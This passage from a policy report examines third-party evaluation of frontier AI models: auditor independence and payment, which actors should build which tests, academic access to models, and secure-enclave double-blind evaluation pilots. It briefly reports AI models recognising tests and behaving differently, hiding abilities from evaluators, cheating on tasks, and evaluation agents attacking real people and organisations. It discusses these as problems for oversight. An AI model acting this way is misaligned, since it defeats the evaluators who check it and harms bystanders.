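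The audit levels would make it harder for a company to present a light review as a thorough one, but they wouldn't by themselves make the auditor independent. A company could still pay for a second-level audit and hope the auditor is lenient.

Kalkar and colleagues address payment more directly, proposing that qualified evaluators bid for each job by submitting a test plan. The fund administrator would choose among them on competence first and price second. The company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but couldn't pick one. Evaluators would receive the same pay however many failures they found. Part of the fund would pay for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto the repeats.

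Another proposal is to allow "insufficient evidence" as a result. If a company withheld records, the public result would be that the evaluator couldn't reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass by withholding them. An independent authority would settle disputes about access.

The proposal is weaker on publication. The company and the oversight body would get the full report, and the public would get a structured statement of the scope, result and limitations. Institutions that study whether test methods work would get only anonymous, combined findings. Liu's audit of AI leaderboards would have been impossible on those terms, because it relied on regrading individual records to find errors. Researchers who study whether test methods work would need secure access to such records.

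The Federation of American Scientists makes a narrower proposal. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both sets the classified standard for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The federation wants outside assessors to check this work, and suggests federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term research for government agencies under agreements that restrict outside work. Its examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, so universities would have a role in decision-oriented testing with access to classified information.

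These centres wouldn't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. However, they would still have a conflict of interest with the government, because they would depend on the Defense Department. The NSA is part of that department, so a centre that criticised the NSA's benchmark would be criticising another part of the department that supports it.

US states have started to pass laws without most of these arrangements. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law doesn't name a body to decide who qualifies. California passed a licensing scheme for evaluators in September 2026 but doesn't require any company to use them. Connecticut is piloting up to five approved evaluators, and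 companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This encourages companies to volunteer for evaluation, but also to look for a lenient evaluator.

### Lenient evaluators, scarce experts and job moves

A licence doesn't stop evaluators from competing to be lenient; credit rating agencies did so even with government approval. Under the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, companies couldn't choose their evaluator, and the oversight body would inspect a mixture of random, high-stakes and disputed evaluations. Evaluators with repeated serious failures could lose their licence. This design is closer to the Gujarat system than standard contract terms are, so it has better evidence behind it. Companies could still lobby the fund administrator, so the proposal gives them no role in governing it.

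The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation, subcontracting and groups of organisations that pool their skills. Kalkar and colleagues would also spend part of the fund on training and new evaluators, and license each organisation only for the kinds of work it can do. The oversight body would at first judge expertise and record-keeping, then require proven methods as researchers develop them. These steps are sensible but will take years, and Illinois's audits begin in 2028. If demand grows faster than the supply of evaluators, cheap checklist audits are likely.

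Many people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a developer or could get a job at one. An evaluator who hopes to join a company may not want to embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move from a developer to an evaluator or the reverse. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude evaluators if they or their close family own shares in the company, and would stop evaluators from selling it advice on fixing the problems they find.

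Cooling-off periods make the shortage worse because they keep experienced people out of work they could do well. A short ban on evaluating one's former employer would rule out less of this work than a ban on evaluating any developer, and would remove the clearest conflict. It would do little about friendships or shared assumptions about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues accept that financial conflicts are easier to manage than political or ideological ones, and recommend more research on the latter.

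The proposers have an interest in the outcome, since compulsory audits would bring work or influence to organisations like theirs. Kalkar and one co-author work at Humane Intelligence, and all four authors belong to organisations concerned with AI evaluation. Brundage's co-authors include staff at METR, Apollo Research and an AI insurance company. Their expertise makes them worth hearing on how evaluations go wrong, but legislators should get separate advice on how much evaluation to buy.

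## By what criteria should an evaluation be assigned to an actor?

If companies no longer choose their own evaluators, someone else has to assign the work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes first identifying who is able to make a given test, then deciding which of them should make it. The procedure is adapted from a study of how other industries divide inspection between public and private bodies.

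### What other industries do

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine inspection regimes, eight American and one European, in areas including aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. For each regime, it records who develops the rules and methods, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

Public bodies were heavily involved in all three stages for aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the public body mostly supervised the auditors. In general, governments did more of the work where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries with only a few large firms.

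Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies, or specialists they appoint, to take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. These tests can reveal how to misuse a model, and a government can hold that information more legitimately than a private firm can. A public body also doesn't need repeat business from the company it inspects. It may be slow, but it might still keep up because so few companies can afford to train frontier models. Under public supervision, private firms could run standard benchmarks and review companies' governance and most of their security.

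The study assumed that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk, and didn't measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. Its measures of risk were also crude. For example, it gauged public concern by counting news search results. On a scale from 1 to 3, accounting scored 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while advanced AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. AI might therefore need inspection only a little stricter than accounting does, or stricter than nuclear cybersecurity does. The case for direct government testing depends on judging the risks to be severe, and the comparison with other industries can't settle whether they are.

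The choice of evaluator also depends on money. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States might need hundreds of auditing staff. At $150,000 each, the lower of the two salary figures they give for AI engineers, the American centre's regular budget of $10 million would pay for about 67 people, with nothing left for computing.

### Who can make a test, and who should

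Thurnherr and colleagues consider four ways to develop a test. A government institute can develop it alone, which protects secrets and keeps the work independent of companies but uses a lot of public money and does little to help other evaluators grow. It can work with contractors, as UK AISI did when SpecterOps helped build its Zero Energy range, which brings in specialists but requires more coordination. Governments, foundations or companies can instead fund outsiders to work independently, which encourages experiments and replication but gives the funder less control over quality. The AI company can also make the test itself, which is cheap and draws on its expertise but creates an obvious conflict of interest.

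To choose among these, Thurnherr and colleagues promise nine criteria but number only eight. Four concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary subject expertise is
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgently anyone needs the test
- how strong the developer of the test's own reasons are for preventing the harm

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it requires
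- how much it costs
- what technical skills it takes
- how easily someone else could verify that the test works

Making a test may require less access to a model than running the test does. A set of chemistry questions can be ready before the model exists, but a method that depends on finding one model's weak points can be developed only after that model exists. If the developer plans to release the model's weights, the test's makers also need to be able to retrain the model, since criminals will be able to retrain it.

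The first step in assigning an evaluation is to rule out actors who lack the necessary skills, clearance, access or money. The second is to consider which of the rest would be fastest or most efficient, and which are independent enough given how important it is to prevent the harm. If a capable actor has a conflict of interest, it also matters whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work, and how long that would take.

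One of the memo's examples is a human uplift study that tests whether a model helps novices towards biological weapons using unclassified information. Thurnherr and colleagues reason that such a study needs subject expertise but no secrets, little technical skill and relatively little money. They conclude that governments should fund several outside groups to develop such tests, and perhaps require companies to develop some too.

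The novice trial cost $1.9 million, which casts doubt on the memo's cost estimate. That figure includes running the study as well as designing it, but the two are hard to separate when the test is an experiment on people. A funder who relied on the estimate could pick a group that appeared qualified but ran out of money halfway through.

Several of the memo's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, SecureBio or UK AISI, the sort of organisations that would receive this work. This is a reason to check whether the memo's conclusions follow from its criteria, though not to reject the criteria themselves.

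### Producing facts and judging them

An evaluation involves making a test, running it, and deciding what the result means for the company's overall risk. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* (2026), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, separates generating facts from analysing evidence. It puts METR's and UK AISI's tests for dangerous capabilities in the first category, and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report in the second. METR's four-company pilot did both.

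Shlegeris doubts that one organisation needs to both run tests and assess a company as a whole, because the skills are different. For example, the people who try to break into a company's computers needn't work for the organisation that assesses the company. Shlegeris also suspects that when AI is most dangerous, companies will produce most of the relevant facts and outsiders only a few. If so, an outsider's ability to judge a company's evidence may matter more than its ability to run tests.

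The separation can go too far, though. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how it treated cheating that an analyst who received only one figure would have been badly misled. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. An independent judge therefore needs the records of the test and a chance to question the people who ran it.

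### Three worked assignments

The table below applies the eight criteria to three pieces of work, and the two-step sort follows for each.

| Criterion | Chemical-weapons test with classified data | Autonomous hacking test on an unreleased model | Multi-year study of benchmark scores and real effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | Very rare | Fairly rare, but found in companies, universities and government | Measurement, statistics and field research |
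| Classified information | Essential | Useful for some targets | Unnecessary for most subjects |
| Urgency | High before a release | High before a release | No single deadline |
| Reasons to prevent the harm | Strongest in government | Mixed in companies, because most victims are outsiders | Unclear, because the study covers many risks |
| Model access | Helpful-only version, perhaps with fine-tuning | Unreleased model without cyber safeguards | Several generations of models, plus data on their use |
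| Cost | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Technical skill | Elicitation | Elicitation, network engineering and containment | Study design and long-term data management |
| Ease of verification | Low, because few people may see the test | High for a success, low for a failure | High if researchers publish their plan and data |

Suppose a government knows which step held back a real chemical-weapons programme and wants to find out whether a model could supply it. The need for security clearance rules out nearly all academics and most non-profits. Some company employees have clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues note that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material. That leaves government weapons specialists, an institute that works with them, and perhaps a few cleared contractors. The American centre leads only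 unclassified evaluations, so in the United States a defence or intelligence agency would have to lead this one.

The candidates differ little on speed in the second step. A government agency has no model to sell, so it also does well on independence. Verification is the weak point, because hardly anyone outside could tell whether the questions were good. The best assignment is for government specialists to make and run the test, and for a second cleared team that had no part in it to judge the result. The developer would supply a helpful-only model and someone who can explain odd behaviour.

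The classified part should be as small as possible. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating the need for clearances, because many useful tests of biological risk measure only whether a model can guide or troubleshoot ordinary laboratory work. The same is probably true of chemistry. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. Scale produced it through a partnership with the American centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). An agency could use such a benchmark for general chemistry and keep its cleared staff for the questions that nobody else can write.

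Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks and needs to know whether the model can break into a well-defended network without help.

Few actors can run this test, because it requires the unreleased model, a simulated network and a lot of computing. The developer has all three or can get them, and UK AISI has had them for OpenAI's models. Most universities can't run it because they lack access. But many more actors can build the test, since a simulated network doesn't depend on a particular model. Security companies and university groups can prepare one months earlier, as Carnegie Mellon's researchers did with their benchmark for software exploits. Assigning the whole evaluation as a single job would have excluded these companies and groups.

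In the second step, the developer is faster and the government institute is more independent. How easily someone else could verify the result helps decide how to divide the work. If the developer reports that its model took over the network, an outsider can confirm this from the logs. Logs of a failed attempt are much less convincing as evidence that the model lacks the ability, because poor elicitation could also explain the failure. The developer should therefore test first, and an institute should make its own attempt before release, particularly if the model failed in the developer's test.

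The memo's criteria cover whether an evaluator can get access to a dangerous model, but not whether it can contain one. UK AISI would easily have passed the first step in July 2026, when its agents attacked real people and organisations during a test. Evaluators should have to show that they can contain a model before they receive one without safeguards.

Suppose a funder wants to study models over five years to find out whether higher benchmark scores predict what people achieve with the models, or how much harm the models do. No single actor passes the first step. Universities have the measurement specialists but rarely the money or the data. Companies that build products on AI models have records of how people use them. Weidinger and colleagues thought this put those companies in a key position to study wider effects on society. Active Site has run one large trial, but this study would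 need a series of them.

Speed is little help in choosing an actor in the second step, because the study must observe five years of use whoever runs it. Developers do worst on independence, since the study might discredit the tests behind their release decisions. A benchmark's makers have a similar conflict of interest. Verification is easier than in the other two cases, because the researchers can publish their plan in advance and let others reanalyse the data. A university group with long-term outside funding should probably lead, with companies supplying usage data and a non-profit or government institute helping to run the trials. This arrangement is possible only if the sort allows a project to be assigned to a partnership.

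### When the criteria conflict

Thurnherr and colleagues give no weights for their criteria and don't claim that the framework is detailed enough to settle every decision. The weights matter because the fastest candidate is often the least independent. If a developer scores 3 for speed and 1 for independence, and an institute scores the reverse, equal weights produce a tie, so whoever sets the weights decides the result.

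According to the memo, speed matters more when harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, and independence matters more when the harm would be severe. But a danger can be both near and severe, in which case these criteria favour the developer for its speed and the institute for its independence.

The best way to decide who should build an evaluation is to ask how quickly someone else could verify it. Suppose a model is due for release in three weeks, and the developer could build a test in one week while an institute would need two months. If an independent team could find any serious fault in the developer's test within a week, the developer should build it and the other team should check it. If checking would take a month, the developer's speed would help little, because nobody would know before release whether to trust the result. The developer would then have to delay the release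 or keep tight safeguards in place until the check was finished.

A bigger difficulty is that developers partly control who counts as capable. An evaluator with excellent staff can still fail the first step because a company won't give it access to a model. UK AISI reportedly lost early access to new American models in September 2026, though its skills hadn't changed. A fair process would try to fix missing access before ruling an evaluator out. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could require companies to share access, or negotiate it on behalf of outside evaluators.

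An evaluator's skills can also change. If only experienced evaluators get work, the others cannot gain experience. Stein and colleagues advise government institutes to build their expertise by doing audits. The same reasoning applies to Kenya's institute, which wrote tasks for an international test that Singapore's institute then ran.

### Why the framework fits research poorly

The memo is about developing tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards. Foundational research examines whether such tests work, and several of the criteria produce odd results when applied to it. A study of validity has no release date to meet, so it always looks less urgent than the next test, even if that test relies on an assumption nobody has checked. Its methods may apply to biology, hacking and persuasion, so it is hard to say which experts should lead it. A replication that finds nothing new looks inefficient,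 although it may be the only reason to believe the original result.

Stein and colleagues leave a similar gap. Because they focused on audits that regulators require, they didn't list academics as a separate type of auditor, though they thought publicly appointed auditors could include academics. But they advised evaluators to develop methods on open models and transfer them to closed ones, which many university groups could do.

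Both groups value research on evaluation. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend grants and computing resources for academics, and see replication by independent groups as a benefit of funding outsiders. This advice is about building up the field, but the sorting procedure has no step for assigning validity studies to the people best able to do them.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) suggests a better starting point for research. It sorts problems into three groups: those that lack a scientific consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on the answer but haven't put it into practice. It then identifies who is best placed to work on each problem. The question of whether a model's score on a biology benchmark predicts what a novice can do with its help belongs in the first group, so it makes sense to fund several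 research teams with different methods. The lack of error margins in benchmark papers looks more like a problem from the third group, because statisticians already know how to calculate them. A conference or standards body that required error margins would do more to fix this than another research project.

### One evaluator or several?

So far, each task has gone to one actor or one partnership. Specialisation has clear advantages when experts are scarce. A team that tests models' hacking ability all year will get better at testing it, and the developer has to support only one group of outsiders. Each additional team with access to a helpful-only model also adds another chance of a leak or an accident.

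Assigning an evaluation to a single team risks making everyone depend on it. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that budget cuts could turn government institutes into a "single point of failure". In 2026, political decisions in Washington had much the same effect on the American and British institutes, without any budget cut.

A second team can also catch some of the first team's mistakes. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. But they may use the same benchmark or software, or test a model that hides its ability from both. If such a shared problem accounts for half of the 20%, both will miss the ability about 11% of the time. A second team is therefore much more valuable when it uses a different method.

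Having two teams run the same evaluation also produces more false alarms. If each team wrongly reports a danger 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will do so 19% of the time. A company or regulator should decide in advance what happens when the teams disagree, or it will be tempted to believe whichever result it prefers.

An outside evaluator doesn't always need to repeat a developer's tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, lists confirmation, in which an outsider examines how the developer carried out its own tests, as one of three main functions of outside assessment. Confirmation costs less than repeating the tests and needs less access to the model. However, it may be limited to what the developer chose to test, and so miss a danger that the developer never considered.

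It helps to distinguish producing evidence from judging it. Once a team has run an expensive test, several others can read the same records without using the model again, so judging is usually cheaper to duplicate than testing. Duplicate judging is useful wherever honest experts might interpret a result differently, but it can't make up for a test that nobody ran or an ability that nobody managed to elicit.

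A second, separate test is most worth doing when the first found no danger and the decision would be hard to reverse, as with the release of a model's weights. For Kimi K3, separate assessments by the British and American institutes would have protected better against a shared mistake than their joint one did. But with so little time before the planned release, each would probably have covered less.

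## What access would let academics study whether evaluations are valid?

Academics who study whether evaluations work need different access from teams that test a model before release. They can usually wait until the model is public, but they may need it to stay unchanged for years. They also need things besides the model, such as records of other people's tests or data on how the public uses it.

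### What each question requires

The table below matches five questions about a test with the least access that would let a researcher answer them.

| Question about the test | Least access that answers it | Problem with less access |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores repeat? | A fixed model version, and the result for each question in each run | Luck looks the same as a change in the model |
| Had the model already seen the questions? | A way to ask new questions without showing them to the developer | Memory looks like ability |
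| Did the testers elicit the model's full ability? | A helpful-only version and fine-tuning | A refusal or a poor prompt looks like inability |
| Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? | Its written reasoning, plus its internals in case the reasoning doesn't mention the test | Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use |
| Do the scores predict how people use the model, or what harm it does? | Usage data and incident reports for several models | Nobody knows what a score means outside the test |

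Results for individual tasks show where chance affects a model's score. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks in each of two runs. If it passes the same 60 both times, running those tasks again will add very little information. If it instead has a 60% chance of passing each task, the two runs will share only about 36 passes (0.6 × 0.6 × 100), and further runs will make the estimate more precise. A researcher who sees only averages can't tell these two cases apart, because both average 60%.

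The researcher also has to know that the model stayed the same between runs, and usually has to trust the developer on this. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research group FAR.AI, says that current methods make it feasible to prove which version is running. Such a proof would also let customers check that they are using the version outsiders tested.

To study elicitation, a researcher can fine-tune a model and compare its new score with the one the testers reported. If the score rises from 40% to 65%, the testers may have missed substantial ability, though the model may also have learned something new from the fine-tuning. Using very little training data makes the second explanation less likely, because a single worked example can hardly teach a model chemistry it didn't know.

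To study whether evaluation scores predict harm, academics need access to many models, including old ones. A correlation of 0.8 between scores and some measure of harm would not be statistically significant across five models (p ≈ 0.10), but it would be strong evidence across ten (p ≈ 0.005). *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that developers often withdraw older models once newer ones are out. It also argues that measuring a model's effects requires data from sources other than the developer.

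Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) suggests crowdsourcing data on how people use models. Researchers then wouldn't need a company's logs, but the data would cover only people who volunteer, which would leave out criminals.

Researchers can also study a company's logs without reading them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot on the French video platform Dailymotion, in which outside researchers used software from the non-profit OpenMined to analyse data on what the platform had shown viewers, without seeing the data. A chatbot company could use the same method to let researchers count requests for help with hacking, for example, and compare the trend with its models' scores on hacking tests.

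### From structured access to a research interface

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) named the idea of letting outsiders use a model without handing it over. Under structured access, the developer limits what people can do with the model and prevents them from getting around those limits by altering or copying it. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example, because researchers could send it text and study the replies but couldn't download it.

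Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, wanted researchers to have deeper access than this. They might send the developer code to study a model's internals and get back only the results, much as medical researchers can analyse health records they aren't allowed to see. They might also get checkpoints from earlier in training, and logins with more access than customers have.

Shevlane saw it as an advantage that a developer can withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful, but withdrawing a model also stops researchers from repeating their studies.

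Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, studied what access researchers need. They collected safety papers that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two smaller organisations had published since 2020, and added relevant papers that cited them. They recorded how researchers had used models in each of the resulting 66 papers, then interviewed 12 researchers.

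Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 used only models built by the researchers' own organisation, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the academic papers used open-source models, five used a company's interface, and two combined several kinds of access. Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they took on.

Missing information also caused problems. One researcher attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model probably hadn't had that training. This made the explanation useless, though the observations may have been sound.

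Evaluation research was easier than most other kinds of research. Interviewees thought ordinary queries were enough for a lot of useful work, provided researchers could automate them and afford enough of them. Research on how models work was the hardest because it requires reading and changing a model's internals.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a research interface with five features beyond ordinary queries:

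- clear information about which model is running, its size and its training
- token probabilities, and control over how the model picks its words
- old versions that stay available after new releases
- fine-tuning, with details of the method
- families of related models that differ in size or training

With these features, academics could answer the table's question about repeated scores and much of the one about elicitation. The list doesn't include usage data or a model's internals. Bucknall and Trager thought internals might become important for evaluation later, and internals probably are important now that models often recognise tests.

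The sample leans towards company research because the search began with companies' papers, and only 15 of the 66 papers were about evaluation. But a year later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) agreed that the available interfaces were too limited for many kinds of research and evaluation.

### How a private test can run on a private model

An ordinary interface keeps the developer's model private but exposes the researcher's questions to the developer, because the developer's computers have to process them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation needs privacy for both sides, and that existing methods protect evaluators less well than developers.

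Leaked questions can ruin a benchmark. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in about half of the 31 models it examined. A researcher can check for leakage by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If a model scores 80% on the public benchmark and 65% on the new questions, some of the public ones were probably in its training data. But once the researcher sends the new questions through the developer's interface, they may end up in the next model's training data.

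A secure enclave is meant to solve this problem. It is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read what is inside. With OpenMined's software, PySyft, a test goes roughly as follows:

1. The researcher or the developer rents an enclave from a cloud company and starts it. Whoever does this can switch it off, but gets no other special powers.
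2. The chip creates a new encryption key and uses it to scramble everything in memory.
3. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs these hashes with a secret key that the chip's maker has certified.
4. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run.
5. The developer can supply a mock model, a fake that accepts the same inputs as the real one. The researcher uses it to write and debug the test.
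6. Both sides send their code and private material to the enclave through encrypted connections. The developer sends the model, and the researcher sends the questions.
7. Each side reviews the other's code. If both approve, the enclave runs the test, delivers the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

The hashes are useful only if people know which software they identify. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the software from it and get the same hash. An outsider can then confirm that the program has no hidden way to send the questions out.

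A developer may also want to keep its code secret, because the code shows how it runs its model. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code while the software checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations. These would include adding two lists of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection.

The data the enclave releases determines what a researcher can study. An average score might be enough to detect leaked questions, but a study of repeated runs needs the result for each question, and an audit like Liu's needs the model's answers too. The two sides have to agree on what will be released before the test, because the enclave destroys the rest.

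### What the enclave pilots achieved

OpenMined first tried the whole procedure in 2024, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Neither side risked any secrets, because Anthropic used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of its own, and AISI used five rows from a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the transfer and computing.

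Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test.

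OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents this as the milestone the 2024 pilot missed, because this time two organisations protected assets that were actually confidential. The technical report gives no scores, so this later pilot provides evidence about the procedure but not about Gemini's safety.

The protection was also weaker than the full design called for. Gemini depended on some of Google's own code, which the team thought would take too much work to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system and get the same hash. Google also ran the service that signed and verified the enclave's report.

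This last weakness undermines the usual argument for trusting an enclave, which is that a cloud company has little reason to spy on its customers. Here the cloud company, Google, also owned the model and might have wanted to see the questions, though there is no sign that it tried to. A second test on a competitor's cloud would be more convincing, as would an attempt by independent experts to extract the questions. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the rest work for organisations that took part or helped.

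Scale is another problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that was about a year old, ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take at least 13 such chips. The enclave would then have to protect the traffic between chips, because the timing of that traffic could reveal something about the model's design.

OpenMined has tried a similar approach with training data. Its *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a project in which an outside evaluator studied a private dataset held by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The evaluator wrote the analysis using mock data, according to EleutherAI, then applied it to the real data to estimate how much harmful material a model could have learned from. Researchers could use the same method to search training data for benchmark questions,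 but the developer would have to make all of its real training data available.

In March 2026 the American government centre, then called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says that the two will study ways to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards, including standards for measuring whether AI makes workers more productive. This could help with the table's question about prediction. The announcement neither commits any developer to provide a model nor offers academics a place in the work.

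### Other routes to a model

| Route | Status in late 2026 | Who can use it | Does it reach current closed frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in a secure enclave | Two evaluators had tested one proprietary model | Evaluators who reach an agreement with a developer | Not yet |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | A working service | Researchers, mainly academics | No, only open-weight models |
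| NIST's testing programme with hidden data | Launched by August 2026 | Organisations and researchers who accept its rules | Possibly, but its first tasks are limited to image analysis |
| Placements in institutes or companies | Arranged case by case | People the host invites | Yes, if the host has them |
| Free access under the EU Code | A commitment by companies that sign | Outside evaluators whom the company selects | Yes, after release |

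The National Deep Inference Fabric comes closest to Shevlane's idea of sending code and getting results back. Northeastern University leads it, with money from the US National Science Foundation. It runs large open-weight models on shared computers, and researchers send it experiments that read or change the models' internals. A university group with four GPUs can therefore study a model too large to run on its own hardware.

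The same approach might eventually work for closed models. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggest using NNsight, the software behind the service, to let researchers propose experiments without learning a model's full design. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how much this kind of access would reveal. One thought researchers could trace which parts of a model produced an answer without seeing the numbers inside. Another thought any such service would reveal much of the architecture.

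NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme tests models on data their developers can't see. Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, reports that the programme began with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A researcher can submit an unpublished dataset and learn how leading models perform on it. This is simpler than an enclave because both sides trust NIST to keep the data out of training. The programme could help show whether public scores depend on leaked questions, but it won't help with elicitation or with models that recognise when they are being tested.

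A placement at a government institute or a company can give an academic far more access than any interface. Chris Summerfield of Oxford, for example, joined UK AISI in 2024 in a job that included a role in testing frontier models. Companies have also begun to let evaluators from METR and Apollo Research work inside them, although those agreements are for assessing risk. Placements have drawbacks for validity research because outside colleagues can't repeat the work and the host may review what the researcher publishes.

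Companies that sign the EU Code promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). The Code also provides for free access after release and requires companies to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. This may be the most useful route for academics in principle, because it includes access to model versions with few safeguards and to the models' written reasoning. But the access is meant for monitoring a model's risks, so a company could turn down a team that wanted to rerun an old benchmark 20 times, on the grounds that the study was about the benchmark and not the model.

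### What would it cost, and is it safe?

Enclave software has been expensive to build, but the funder pays for it once and other evaluators can then use it. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year grant of $10.9 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which would pay for five trials like the one that tested novices in a laboratory. The encryption slows the computing by less than 5%.

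The main ongoing requirement is people's time. Trask, Messing and colleagues think legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than hardware does. A company might need weeks to complete its first agreement with a university, and the university's own approvals can also be slow. A standard contract and a list of tests that companies have already approved would probably help academics more than faster chips would.

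Some of the most useful measures are much cheaper. A developer could publish in its system cards the result for each question as well as the averages, leaving out dangerous questions. It could also store retired models and run them for researchers for a week or two each quarter, which would cost less than keeping them available all year.

Hurel and colleagues offer the most detailed guidance on security. Their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, followed three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with 39 experts altogether. They rate each kind of access for risks such as theft of the model, accidental leaks and stolen passwords. They rate permission to change a model's internals, which includes fine-tuning, as the most dangerous, and ordinary queries and evaluation results as the least. The ratings are expert judgements, and Google supported the project.

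By these ratings, research on whether scores repeat is fairly safe, but research on elicitation needs stricter controls. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access their work requires and having it expire automatically. They also list controls such as screening staff, running sensitive work in enclaves, and checking an evaluator's security before granting access.

Several of these controls suit a four-week test better than a university study. Access that expires automatically could end halfway through a five-year project. Contracts that require evaluators to destroy their data could prevent them from regrading old answers when someone discovers a faulty grader. A secure archive, run by someone other than the developer, could hold the records after the researchers' access ends.

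Hurel and colleagues also want everyone to use the same terms for levels of access, but the same terms already have two meanings. They adopt the levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, but move a model's raw written reasoning from the first level to the second. A researcher studying whether models recognise tests would need to know which version a contract was based on.

### Who chooses the researchers, and who can refuse them?

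Today, the developer of a closed frontier model usually decides which outsiders can access it. It knows the security risks, but it also has a reason to turn down a study that could discredit its own safety tests.

Bucknall and Trager suggest leaving decisions about access to a board that is independent of the company's own research, or to a separate organisation that deals with several companies. Mozilla wants policymakers to create an access programme with an independent intermediary. An intermediary that dealt with several companies could develop expertise in security checks, and researchers would apply once instead of to each company. It would need rules about who counts as a researcher and how much say the companies have.

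Independent selection can still favour famous universities. Bucknall and Trager would give more sensitive access to researchers who have earned more trust, but researchers earn trust partly through previous access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that access programmes could entrench existing inequalities in AI research. One remedy would be to set a minimum standard for security and quality, then draw lots among the proposals that meet it. Shared secure facilities would also help groups that can't afford their own.

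An enclave lets researchers test a model without trusting its developer with the questions, but they still need the developer's permission. The developer has to supply the model and approve the code, so it can refuse a study or withdraw before the next one. NIST's programme also depends on which models are available to it, and a company can leave the EU Code.

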